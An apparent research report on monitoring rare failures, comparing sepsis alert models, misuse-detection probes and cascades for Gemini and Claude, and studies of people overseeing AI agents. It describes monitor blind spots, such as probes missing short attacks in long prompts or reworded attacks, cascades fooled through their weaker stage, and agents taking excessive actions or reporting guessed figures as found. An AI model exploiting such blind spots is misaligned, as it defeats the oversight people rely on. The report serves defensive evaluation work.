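Processing 11,855 actions cost about $35, so processing ten million transcripts with 20 actions each would cost roughly $590,000. A developer could spend less by using cheaper models, which found the misconduct about as quickly in these tests, or by processing only a sample, but a sample would probably contain none of the three break-ins. The tool is better suited to finding a habit that a new version of an agent has picked up than an isolated catastrophe.

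### Finding failures and detecting them

Peng and colleagues argue that SAEs have produced disappointing results because they were used for the wrong tasks. In tests such as those of Kantamneni and colleagues, the experimenters already know which concept they want to detect. Peng and colleagues think SAEs do better when someone doesn't yet know which concept matters and wants a list of candidates. For example, in an earlier study led by Movva, researchers looked for features that predict how many readers engage with a news headline, and turned descriptions of those features into hypotheses. More of these hypotheses were statistically significant than those from methods without an SAE, and human raters found them more helpful.

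The argument depends on what happens when a feature is unreliable. A monitor built on the living-room feature misses every French sentence. But someone who only wants to know what a set of English texts has in common can read "living rooms" in the feature's description, check the texts, and then discard the feature. If the description were wrong, checking the texts would reveal it. A monitor prompted to look for living rooms will find them in French too.

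The experiments mostly fit this account. The formatting shortcut in the Anthropic probes was one such discovery, and Kantamneni and colleagues made two more. In a dataset of texts by people and by ChatGPT, an SAE feature for punctuation led them to notice that the ChatGPT texts more often ended in a full stop. In a dataset of sentences labelled for grammar, a feature for ungrammatical text was active on some sentences labelled correct, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco". They had three language models vote on 1,000 of the sentences, and the result differed from the label for a quarter of them.

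Kantamneni and colleagues object that an ordinary probe could have led them to both faults. In a large collection of text, the probe scored punctuation highest, and it also flagged the sentence about tobacco. But they ran these checks when they already knew from the SAE features what to look for, so the checks don't establish that they would have found the faults without an SAE. The formatting shortcut is stronger evidence that SAEs help, because the experimenters there also searched with the ordinary probe's weights, which yielded only weak attacks.

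Other results fit less well. Goodfire's SAE probe detected known kinds of personal data better than the ordinary probes, and Peng and colleagues accept that SAEs may also be useful for detection. Hodoscope supports the idea that readable descriptions help people find unknown failures, but its descriptions are summaries of actions, not SAE features, and nobody has compared the two on the same transcripts.

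Discovery also requires a lot of data. The headline study needed a large set of headlines with known engagement, and each of the three Hodoscope tests used more than 11,000 actions. A search for features that distinguish three break-ins from ordinary transcripts would return many coincidences along with the real signs, and an expert would have to judge which were which. Comparing last month's agent with this month's gives the developer millions of actions from each and needs no failure labels. But it will reveal break-ins only if one of the two agents commits them often enough to form a cluster.

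## Monitors in use: sepsis alerts and misuse detection

Hospitals and AI companies already run monitors on very large numbers of cases. The best documented is the Epic Sepsis Model, which comes with the record-keeping software that Epic Systems sells to American hospitals. It scores each adult patient from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score passes a threshold the hospital has chosen.

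### Two versions of one sepsis alert

Version 1 of Epic's sepsis model, released in 2018, is a penalised logistic regression, which has the same simple form as a points score with more items. But Epic kept it proprietary, and its predictors include antibiotics, which doctors usually order because they already suspect an infection. Version 2, released in 2022, uses boosted decision trees, and each hospital can tune it on its own records. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 healthcare organisations still used version 1.

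*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared versions 1 and 2 of the model on 227,091 hospital visits in four health systems, 7,401 of which involved sepsis. Staff saw alerts only from version 2, while version 1 ran in the background. The AUC was 0.82 to 0.92 for version 2 and 0.65 to 0.84 for version 1, depending on the health system. With thresholds set to catch 60 per cent of sepsis cases, the PPV was 13 to 26 per cent for version 2 and 7 to 14 per cent for version 1.

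| Version 2 | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits with sepsis | 1,345 | 2,326 | 1,880 | 1,850 |
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score that gives 60% recall | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| PPV at that score | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| PPV of a single score, for sepsis within 4 hours | 2% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The finding about thresholds is the most practical. If Michigan had used Emory's threshold of 37, it would have caught fewer than 60 per cent of its sepsis cases, and nothing in the model would have revealed the problem. Wong and colleagues suggest that version 2 is better at detecting infections patients already have when they arrive than infections they develop in hospital, which are more common at large specialist centres such as Michigan.

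Even the 60 per cent figure overstates recall. Epic advises hospitals to ignore scores from the first hour if the patient has no blood count yet, so the study left out patients who became septic in that time. They made up 30 per cent of all sepsis cases at Michigan. If they count as missed, recall there falls to about 42 per cent.

Version 1 had already performed poorly at other sites. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, but *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* puts the average at 0.65 across 922,754 patients. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that version 1 caught 14.7 per cent of sepsis cases within a six-hour window in two Houston emergency departments, with a PPV of 7.6 per cent. Among patients with both an alert and sepsis, half of the alerts came after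 the sepsis had begun.

When Epic changed the type of model, it also changed the predictors and the definition of sepsis used in training, and added local tuning. Nobody has published a comparison in which a regression got the same improvements, so there is not enough evidence to conclude that boosted trees predict sepsis better than regression.

### One verdict per patient or one every 15 minutes

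The last two rows of the table describe the same model at the same threshold. The last row looks far worse because it uses a different definition of a correct flag.

Suppose a patient develops sepsis at the end of a three-day stay, and all 288 of the model's scores during the stay are above the threshold. This is one success if we count by patient. If we count by score instead, and treat an alert as correct only in the four hours before sepsis, the last 16 scores are correct and the other 272 are false alarms, a PPV of about 6 per cent. Patients who never develop sepsis add more false alarms.

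In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) evaluated version 2 per patient and per prediction on 31,951 hospital stays in the Boston area, 1,049 of them with sepsis. For the per-patient evaluation, they took the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis, or the highest score of the whole stay for patients without sepsis. For the per-prediction evaluation, they took the highest score of the past two hours, every hour, and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight hours.

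| | Per patient | Per prediction |
|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.86 | 0.62 |
| PPV | 14.5% | 4% |
| False alerts for each true one | 6 | 24 |

They give two reasons why the first column overstates performance. It selects scores using the time sepsis began, so it leaves out any false alarms earlier in a septic patient's stay. Also, patients without sepsis typically stayed for less than five hours and those with sepsis for almost seven days, so most negatives had little time to produce a high score.

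The AUC of 0.62 is unusually low, though. Wong and colleagues found 0.75 to 0.86 per prediction with a limit of four hours, and *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) reports 0.84 with a limit of eight hours. Both groups tested locally tuned models, whereas Tuttle and colleagues used Epic's standard version. Tuttle and colleagues also calculated a separate AUC for each hour of the stay and averaged the results. Most sepsis began within 12 hours of arrival, and alerts were most frequent in the first two hours. Scoring new arrivals higher than patients on their fourth day would therefore raise an AUC that pools all hours, but not an hourly AUC.

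Both ways of counting are valid. The first works for a hospital that wants a list of patients to watch, while the second is closer to what a nurse who has to respond to each alert will experience. Many hospitals silence repeated alerts for some hours, which Wong and colleagues recommend to reduce the load on staff. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated silencing alerts for eight hours after each one, the AUC fell to 0.53, because a false alert in the morning can suppress a correct one in the afternoon.

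The choice of unit also matters for the developer with ten million transcripts. A monitor that scores each of an agent's actions will have a much lower PPV per action than per transcript, so published PPVs are comparable only if they use the same unit.

### What plentiful labels leave for inspection to do

Wong and colleagues could test the model on so many patients because a program computed the labels, so no specialist had to read the records. The program counted a visit as sepsis if staff took a culture, gave at least two doses of antibiotics at around the same time, and a standard score for organ failure rose by two points or more. Even Michigan had 1,345 positives, enough to estimate that recall at the threshold used there was between 57 and 62 per cent, with 95 per cent confidence. An estimate based on five known break-ins would have a far wider range.

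Computed labels are plentiful, but they depend on the definition of sepsis used. When Dutta and colleagues applied three official definitions to the same 198,494 visits, they got 5,832, 3,881 and 2,366 positives, with AUCs of 0.89, 0.85 and 0.94 respectively. The definition therefore mattered almost as much as the hospital did in the study by Wong and colleagues.

With this many labels, a hospital can measure how often a monitor fails, using recall and PPV on its own patients, and choose its own threshold without inspecting the model. Michigan could not have learned from inspecting the model that its threshold should be 14. Measuring performance this way works equally well for trees and for a regression.

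Version 1's use of antibiotic orders as an input is a better argument for inspection. A doctor who orders antibiotics for suspected sepsis raises the patient's score, which may trigger an alert that tells the doctor nothing new. An ordinary test doesn't expose this problem, and may even make the model look more accurate because of it, since the labels also depend on antibiotics. Relying on antibiotic orders is the same kind of fault as relying on the server name that all five known break-ins had in common.

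Anyone who had seen "antibiotics" in a published list of predictors could have raised the problem in minutes, but the formula's simplicity did not help people who were not allowed to see it. The list alone would not have shown how much harm the predictor did. Kamran and colleagues measured this in an earlier study, cited by Dutta and colleagues, by counting only the scores from before treatment began. Version 1's AUC fell from 0.62 to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing.

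Version 2 shows why the second step is necessary. Its AUC for the definition used in training did not fall when Dutta and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for intravenous antibiotics or blood cultures, although a strict reader might have rejected the model because it also uses medication data. The AUC dropped to 0.75 when they instead used the first order for lactate, a blood test that doctors request when they suspect sepsis. But the AUC-PR rose, which suggests that this restriction also changed the mix of patients. Wong and colleagues found a loss of at most 0.02 in a similar check on lactate orders.

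So where labels are plentiful, the case for a readable model is narrower than it is for the developer. Reading the model helps hospitals choose a test, which they can then run on their labelled data. Hospitals could have run the timing test on version 1 without seeing its formula, but hundreds of them used it for years before the results came out. If Epic had published the list of predictors, someone would probably have run the test sooner. Publishing that list doesn't require a simple model, since Epic could equally publish the inputs of version 2.

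### Probes that lose a request in a long prompt

Unlike with sepsis, no program can compute from a log whether somebody is asking an AI system for help with a cyberattack. Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained their probes for Gemini on 3,175 prompts, including 1,969 attacks. Specialists had labelled the short attacks, and the team generated a few longer conversations artificially. However, Gemini users can submit prompts of up to about a million tokens, such as an entire code base with a question about it.

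A probe that averages over all tokens fails on long prompts that contain a short harmful request, because the request barely changes the average. If the request takes up 100 tokens of a 900,000-token prompt, it makes up about one part in 9,000 of the average. An attention probe, which learns to give some tokens more weight, can handle longer prompts but eventually has the same problem. Suppose ten relevant tokens each get 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary one. They carry 91 per cent of the total weight in a prompt of 1,000 tokens, but only about 1 per cent in a prompt of 900,000.

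Using the highest token score avoids this dilution but makes false alarms more likely on long prompts. If an ordinary token has a one-in-a-million chance of a very high score, a prompt with 900,000 ordinary tokens has a 59 per cent chance of containing at least one such score.

The researchers' solution was to average over a short window of ten tokens, slide it along the prompt and keep the highest average. With attention weights α and token scores v, the window that ends at token t has the score

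(sum of αⱼvⱼ over the ten tokens) / (sum of αⱼ over the ten tokens)

Suppose a monitor averages token scores over a window of three tokens, weighted equally. A harmless text with token scores of 0, 0, 9, 0 and 0 has a highest average of 3, while a dangerous passage with scores of 0, 5, 6, 7 and 0 has a highest average of 6. Ranking the texts by their highest single-token score would have put the harmless text first, at 9 against 7.

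| Method, with probes trained on short prompts | Long attacks missed | Ordinary long prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all tokens | 99% | 0.5% |
| Attention-weighted average | 88% | 0.0% |
| Highest single token | 0.4% | 7.8% |
| Highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% |
| Highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The percentages for missed attacks are consistent with a test set of 231 prompts, of which the window probe missed seven. These counts are enough to show that the probe misses fewer attacks than the two averages, but not that it misses fewer than Gemini 2.5 Flash, the language model used as a prompted monitor.

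Kramár and colleagues also trained an attention probe directly on long prompts. It did slightly better overall than the new design but cost 22 times as much to train. The new design did not save expert labels, because the team had made the long prompts automatically from short ones that specialists had already labelled. They still needed labels to discover the failure and choose the remedy. For example, they trained each design from 100 random starting points and kept the version that did best on separate validation prompts, and three positives would be too few to make that choice reliably.

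The remedy also does not carry over to other distribution shifts. The window probe missed 42 per cent of attacks that a language model had reworded, and Flash missed 21 per cent of them. No method compared was best on every kind of test.

### A cheap monitor in front of an expensive one

A false positive rate of 1.2 per cent is too high for blocking requests, but it is acceptable if a flag only leads to a second check, as in a cascade. In the Gemini version, a prompt passes if its probe score is below a lower threshold and counts as an attack if its score is above an upper one. A prompted language model, Flash, classifies the rest. The best setting sends about 8 per cent of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives 3 per cent for the same setting. At this setting the cascade made fewer errors than either monitor alone, but the error margins were wide and the team chose the setting using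 the test data. Google has since deployed probes of this kind with Gemini.

Anthropic had studied the economics earlier. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, looked for requests related to biological weapons. They calculated the cost of a cascade as

cost of first monitor + f × cost of second monitor

where f is the share of harmless prompts that reach the second monitor. If the first costs 0.1 per cent as much as the main model, the second costs as much as the main model and f is 5 per cent, the cascade costs 5.1 per cent as much as the main model.

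Their best low-compute probe kept a running average of token scores, in which each new token counts for half, and took the highest value that average reached. It performed about as well as a separate fine-tuned model 2 per cent the size of the monitored model. A probe that averaged all tokens did worse than the smallest model they tried. The running average does not suit every task. In the Gemini results, it flagged 13.6 per cent of ordinary long prompts and 75 per cent of harmless conversations about computer security.

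Anthropic's probes needed no hand-labelled prompts for training. Claude models wrote about 70,000 examples, half of them harmful, from a "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. People can read and amend the constitution, although they can't interpret the resulting probes.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a later system that runs on a much larger scale. Its probe reads every exchange with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as the answer is being written. In a trial on real traffic in December 2025, the probe passed about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a fine-tuned Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score combined the two monitors' scores with nearly equal weights, and the system would have refused 0.05 per cent of requests. It used about a fortieth as much compute as an earlier design in which a fine-tuned model read every exchange.

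Each training example had one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to make a prediction after every token. Ordinary training would lead it to flag the harmless opening of a harmful exchange as suspicious. The researchers instead gave most weight to the tokens where the probe assigned the highest probability of harm, so they did not have to label each token. They used only about a quarter of the available examples, because more examples of the same kind did not improve such a restricted probe.

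The probe's different design also gave it some of the independence that people hope for from a second monitor, which is meant to catch what the first one misses. On about 7,000 recorded attack attempts, the probe's scores agreed less with those of a separate fine-tuned model than two fine-tuned models' scores agreed with each other. Combining the probe with the larger fine-tuned model also worked better than combining the two fine-tuned models, even though all of them had learned from similar data.

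To estimate what the system misses, Anthropic paid people to attack it. They found one serious weakness in about 1,700 hours and 198,000 attempts. The result is strong evidence about determined attackers, and the method is a good way to produce positives that ordinary traffic rarely supplies. However, recall on real traffic remains unknown because nobody knows how many harmful exchanges that traffic contained. The number of harmless requests refused also cannot be calculated from the overall refusal rate of 0.05 per cent.

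The second monitor in a cascade never checks what the first stage clears, so if the probe clears 10 per cent of attacks, the recall of the whole system is at most 90 per cent, however good the second monitor is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that attackers might need to fool only the weaker model, and they did not test their own cascades against people trying to do so.

### How use changes the labels

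Once a monitor is in service, its flags affect which cases later get labels, and what those labels are.

If a monitor flags 90 of 100 dangerous transcripts and reviewers read only what it flags, they will know of only those 90, and its recall will appear to be 100 per cent. If engineers then retrain the monitor with every unflagged transcript labelled harmless, the ten it missed will be mislabelled in the training data. A developer can have a language model reread a random sample of the unflagged transcripts, which is cheaper than using experts but will find only failures that the language model can detect.

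A sepsis alert can also create a positive label by prompting a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that the label requires. The alert then seems correct whether or not the patient was septic. A septic patient whom nobody treats never gets the label. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that this may have inflated their results for version 2, whose alerts staff could see. The effect was probably modest, because the share of patients with sepsis did not change when the hospitals switched versions. Two other studies, by Tuttle and colleagues and by Dutta and colleagues, tested version 2 while staff could not see its scores. Their per-patient AUCs, 0.86 and 0.89, lie within the same range.

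Treatment can also remove a positive from the records by preventing the deterioration a monitor predicted. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients would deteriorate without help, and a monitor flags 200 patients, including 80 of those 100. Its PPV is 40 per cent and its recall 80 per cent. Doctors treat everyone it flags and prevent deterioration in half of the 80. The records now show 40 deteriorations among the flagged patients and 20 among the others, so the PPV seems to be 20 per cent and the recall 67 per cent. More effective treatment would lower both figures further.

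In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) ran a simulation using a published hospital model. They made treatment more frequent and more effective without changing the model, and its apparent AUC dropped substantially. A hospital that concluded from this drop that the model had got worse might replace a monitor that was saving lives.

They propose a correction. In its simplest form, for the case above,

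true PPV = observed PPV + (deteriorations prevented / patients flagged)

which gives 20% + 40/200, or 40 per cent. In simulations, the full method recovered the true recall and PPV closely. But someone has to estimate how many deteriorations the treatment prevented, and that requires data on everything that influences both who gets treated and who deteriorates. No test can confirm that the data are complete. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, which rules out a sepsis score that changes every 15 minutes.

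The alternatives have problems too. A hospital could hide the alerts for a random group of patients, which gives labels the alerts haven't affected but may deny those patients useful warnings. It could track whether fewer patients die, but deaths may stay level because doctors ignore good alerts or have no effective treatment to offer. Adding treatment to the model as a predictor can make matters worse, since the model then tends to learn that treated patients are at higher risk, which is much the same mistake as with the antibiotics in version 1.

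AI companies have one advantage over hospitals. Blocking an answer prevents the harm but keeps the request, so a reviewer can still judge what the user was asking for. Stopping an agent halfway through a task creates a problem closer to the hospital's, because nobody will see what the agent would have done next.

### Guidance on late and altered outcomes

Sepsis labels that depend on billing codes or a review of the notes typically arrive after days or weeks, according to *Validation is not enough* (2026). In the meantime, hospitals can track missing data, delays in the data feed, how often alerts fire, and how long staff take to respond. These signals can show that a laboratory has stopped sending results, but not that the monitor has begun to miss a new kind of patient while firing as often as before.

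*Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* (2022) suggests tracking an earlier outcome as a warning sign, for example five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. This shortens the wait, but treatment can alter the earlier outcome too.

Regulators have asked for monitoring but have not settled how to do it. In draft guidance from January 2025, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) recommended that developers of AI-enabled devices have a plan for monitoring them after release, according to MedTech Dive. In 2026, the agency was still planning a framework for evaluating performance in real use, according to *AI as health care*, by the law firm Hogan Lovells. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI* (2026) leaves the question of how to check predicted risks when labels are late or sparse to future research, and *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (2026) found little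 direct evidence on live monitoring of any kind. Only 58.1 per cent of US hospitals in a national sample monitored their AI tools after introducing them in 2024, according to a survey cited in *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration* (2026).

Hogan Lovells also notes that the FDA is relaxing its oversight of tools whose analysis clinicians can review. This gives developers a reason to make their tools easier to follow, but reviewing one recommendation at a time would not necessarily have exposed the fault in version 1. A high score for a patient on antibiotics looks reasonable, because such patients often have an infection. A doctor could have spotted the problem only by asking whether the antibiotics were ordered before the alert.

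## Experiments with people who oversee a model

The case for readable monitors when failures are scarce assumes that someone who can read a monitor will notice when it is wrong. That person might be an engineer who reads the monitor before use, or a reviewer who later looks at how it produced a flag to decide whether to believe it. Nearly all the experiments so far concern the reviewer.

### Visible weights and apartment prices

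*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of apartments in one New York neighbourhood with help from a linear regression. The regression used two features (bathrooms and floor area) for some participants and eight for others. Some participants saw the weights, while others saw only the predictions. Everyone saw all eight features of each apartment, and the two regressions gave the same rounded prediction on ordinary apartments, so any difference in behaviour on those apartments must come from how the experimenters presented the model.

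The regression added $350,000 for each bathroom, which is reasonable for ordinary apartments but not for unusual ones. It priced a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms $700,000 higher than the same apartment with one bathroom. The experimenters ended the test with two unusual apartments, a real one-bedroom with two bathrooms and an invented one-bedroom with three.

Seeing a model's weights helped people predict its output, but only when the model had two weights. When it had eight, people who saw them all predicted its output less accurately than people who saw none.

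Seeing the model's weights made little difference to how closely people followed it on ordinary apartments. Participants who saw the weights of a two-feature model strayed from its predictions about as far as those who used an eight-feature model with hidden weights. Both groups would have been more accurate on average if they had copied the predictions.

The experimenters had made no prediction about which group would better correct the absurd price of the three-bathroom apartment. In the first experiment, people who saw the weights corrected it less than people who did not.

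| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Effect of seeing the weights on correcting large errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Smaller corrections |
| 2 | 750 | Prices divided by ten | Smaller corrections |
| 3 | 1,000 | People gave their own estimate before they met the model | No significant difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half the participants got a warning about unusual apartments | Smaller corrections without the warning, no significant difference with it |

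In the first two experiments, the smaller corrections appeared only on the apartment with three bathrooms. The two-bathroom apartment may not have been unusual enough to produce them.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the numbers on the screen distracted people from the apartment itself. They also suggest that people anchored on their own guesses. In the first two experiments, participants had to guess the model's prediction before giving a price. Those who understood the model correctly guessed that its prediction would be too high, and then gave a price near that guess. Those who saw no weights wrongly assumed that the model would adjust for the odd layout, so they guessed lower and were less likely to overprice the apartment. Anchoring can't be the whole explanation, because the effect remained in the fourth experiment, which left out the guessing.

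Two simple remedies are to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the monitor's, and to have software warn them when a case is unlike earlier ones. The warning in the fourth experiment was unrealistically accurate, though, because it appeared only on the two absurd apartments. A real detector would also give false warnings, and reviewers might learn to ignore it.

The participants were members of the public pricing apartments, so the results may not hold for engineers or doctors. Readability did help the researchers find apartments that the regression would misprice. They read its weights and saw that it greatly overvalued extra bathrooms, which they note would have been harder with an opaque model. An expert could therefore use the same weight to predict where the model would fail, even though seeing it misled people who were pricing one apartment at a time. Doctors who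 found an absurd rule about asthma in a model of pneumonia risk were also inspecting the model to find its errors in advance.

### Heatmaps and biased advice

In a study published in 2023, Sarah Jabbour and colleagues at the University of Michigan asked 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants to judge written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure, as Malcom and Smith describe in *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*. For each patient, the clinicians said whether pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was present. An AI model also rated each possibility.

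The experimenters had deliberately biased some of the models. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. About half the clinicians also saw a heatmap, which colours the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model. For the biased models, the heatmaps highlighted irrelevant areas, such as bones that had lost density with age.

According to The Hospitalist, each clinician saw two cases without AI, six with it and one with advice from an imaginary colleague. Without help, they judged correctly 73 per cent of the time. The table shows the change from that figure in percentage points.

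| | Prediction only (231 clinicians) | Prediction and heatmap (226 clinicians) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 | +4.4 |
| Biased model | −11.3 | −9.1 |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost to the biased models, which the researchers regard as little or no protection. Most of the loss came from clinicians diagnosing conditions the patients did not have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that the team had made the faults obvious and expected people to notice them.

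A heatmap is an explanation added to an opaque model, and it shows which part of the picture mattered but not how the model used it. A clinician who sees a coloured rib can work out that the model is using the patient's age only by knowing that it should be relying on the lungs, that bones thin with age, and that a network can exploit this. A points score with the same fault would contain a line reading "aged 80 or over: 3 points". The study is therefore good evidence against relying on heatmaps but weak evidence about points scores, which it did not include. Clinicians might not object to that line, because pneumonia is more common in old age, so the item looks sensible and only the number of points is wrong.

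*Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a systematic review, describes a smaller study with a similar result for heatmaps. In it, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5 per cent on their own, 87.7 per cent with a model's prediction, and 88.5 per cent with both the prediction and a heatmap. The increase from adding the heatmap was not statistically significant.

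Jabbour's advice is to validate models carefully before hospitals use them. That takes more labelled cases than a developer with three break-ins has.

### Explaining a recording by similar recordings

Some neural networks produce an explanation as part of their calculation. Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, built one, ProtoPMed-EEG, that sorts 50-second recordings of brain waves into seizures, four seizure-like patterns and "other".

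The network first turns a recording into 1,275 numbers. It then compares these with the numbers for 45 stored recordings from real patients, called prototypes. There are five prototypes for each of the six classes and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes, because many recordings fall between two patterns. The score for a class is

Σ (similarity to prototype j) × (connection of prototype j to the class)

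A recording that closely resembles a stored seizure gains points for "seizure" and loses points for the other classes. A doctor sees the most similar prototypes next to the new recording and can judge whether they look alike. Unlike a simplified copy of a model, this explanation is always consistent with the prediction, because the prediction is calculated from it.

ProtoPMed-EEG had an average AUC of 0.91, against 0.89 for SPaRCNet, a network that doesn't explain its outputs. For seizures, the rarest class, its AUC-PR was 0.25, against 0.19 for SPaRCNet. At a second hospital, ProtoPMed-EEG's average AUC fell to 0.85.

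ProtoPMed-EEG started from SPaRCNet's weights and was trained further, so this is not purely a comparison between a readable model and an opaque one. It also used 50 seconds of each recording, while SPaRCNet was designed for 10, so some of the gain may come from the extra context. The lead is also less certain than the very small p-values suggest, because many test recordings came from the same patients. When Barnett and colleagues resampled whole patients, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher average AUC in 77 per cent of the resamples. It is safer to conclude that adding the prototypes did not reduce accuracy.

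They then gave 100 recordings to eight medical workers who were not specialists in reading brain waves. Each person classified the recordings twice, two weeks apart, once with the network's help and once without. With help, average accuracy rose from 47 to 71 per cent, and all eight people improved, by 11 to 39 percentage points. They took 32 seconds per recording with help and 25 without.

But the screen showed the network's predicted probabilities as well as a similar prototype, and no group saw the probabilities alone, so readers may have improved simply by copying the most probable class. Agreement between readers also rose, which would happen if they all copied the same suggestion, even if it was wrong. The experimenters had chosen recordings on which experts largely agreed, with equal numbers from each class, so readers saw few of the ambiguous cases where a second opinion is most useful.

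On these data, a flexible network's reasoning could be made partly readable without losing accuracy. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that only the last steps are readable. A doctor can see that the network treats two recordings as similar, but has to guess whether it is responding to the height of the waves, their spacing or something irrelevant. The network also needed many labels. The full dataset held 50,697 recordings, labelled by 124 raters, and every candidate prototype had at least 20 expert votes.

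Combining a network like this one with a scorecard may suit hospitals better than using either alone, though this study did not test the combination. The network could suggest some of the patterns that specialists now note by hand for the 2HELPS2B seizure score, with an example of each for a neurologist to check, and the scorecard would then calculate the total.

The developer could copy the idea by showing reviewers the known break-in that most resembles each flagged transcript, which needs no more than three positives. But a harmless transcript that merely mentions the same server could look like a convincing match.

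### Checking the output of AI systems

Reviewers of AI systems usually read text, and the monitor's explanation is often text too. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested which parts of such an explanation help. Their participants checked whether sentences written by Google's Gemini were factually accurate. An AI assistant searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about them and gave a verdict.

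The most useful results concern 280 sentences on which the assistant had low confidence. It was right on only 60.5 per cent of these, so participants had many chances to be misled. Ten separate groups of about 72 people saw different parts of its output.

People working alone were right on 71.3 per cent of the sentences that the assistant had judged correctly and 61.5 per cent of those it had misjudged. When they saw only the assistant's search results and quotations, these figures rose to 79.3 and 64.0 per cent, though only the first gain was statistically significant. Adding the assistant's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to 86 per cent on the sentences it had judged correctly, but lowered accuracy on those it had misjudged to significantly below what people achieved alone. These two effects roughly cancelled out. Showing people two opposing arguments, one for "accurate" and one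 for "inaccurate", neither helped nor hurt.

Once the participants had become better at the task, quotations no longer improved their accuracy, and the full output with a confidence score lowered it.

Other experiments find that explanations can make people more compliant without making them more accurate. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), explanations written by a language model did not significantly change people's accuracy, but people followed the predictions more often when given a neutral or mildly persuasive explanation.

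This suggests that a monitor of AI agents should show the reviewer the commands that raised the score before any argument that they amount to a break-in. A reviewer who sees the raw commands can still reach a different conclusion. Spacecraft engineers similarly asked for an alarm that names the affected channels.

In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied people checking an agent that browses the web. In the first study, twelve employees of a technology firm gave the agent several tasks. One task was to find how much a family would save with annual passes to an aquarium. Ten of the twelve completed attempts at this task gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent had estimated a child's ticket price because it could not find the real one, and only three of those users noticed.

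A second study compared three summaries of the agent's work. With a flowchart of its steps, participants recognised 39 per cent of wrong results. With a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, they recognised 65 per cent, though they took longer and the tasks were not the same. People who accepted a wrong result often said the process had looked reasonable. But a sensible plan is poor evidence that the agent carried it out properly. Similarly, sensible rules are poor evidence that a monitoring model has high recall.

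The researchers then built an interface that showed the list with links to the relevant screenshots, and compared it with a plain record of the agent's steps. Twelve new participants each judged four results, half of them wrong, with either interface.

| | Plain record | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 73% | 77% |
| Time taken to recognise a wrong result | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
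| Confidence when accepting a wrong result (1–7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

With 48 judgements per interface, the first row means that people judged 35 results correctly with one interface and 37 with the other. The published breakdown implies that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong results with each interface, and that the two extra correct judgements came from accepting results that were right. The new interface made checking faster, but it also made people more confident when they were wrong. One likely reason is that it put a green tick beside any requirement the agent had recorded as met, even if the record was wrong.

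A readable layout helps with some errors. *From Review to Reuse* (2026) compared a chat log with a diagram of an agent's workflow. People who saw the diagram remembered more of the steps, and it helped most when the mistake was visible in the structure, such as a step that ignored the output of an earlier one. It helped less when the agent had mistaken a fictional place in a CV for a real European one, because the diagram would have looked the same if the place had been real.

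Rules that people write themselves are very readable, but they don't guarantee careful decisions. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond its task. Some participants first set rules for spending, sending, deleting and reading private information. They blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the excessive actions than people who were asked to approve each action separately. Most had set their rules to "ask", so the protection still depended on their answers, and participants had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went through. The groups differed in several ways, so the rules may not have caused the difference.

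### Rare errors and tired reviewers

The participants in these studies faced errors far more often than most reviewers would. Half of the results in the last agent study were wrong, as were about 40 per cent of the assistant's verdicts and seven of the 18 actions. Even the absurd apartments made up two cases in twelve. Sessions lasted a few hours at most, and participants knew they were being tested.

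With the monitor in the first example, a reviewer reads about 112 flags for each real one. After a week of false alarms, the reviewer may dismiss the real one too, whatever explanation comes with it. Explaining individual flags can help reviewers discard false alarms, but it can't raise the monitor's recall, because reviewers never see the dangerous transcripts that the monitor clears.

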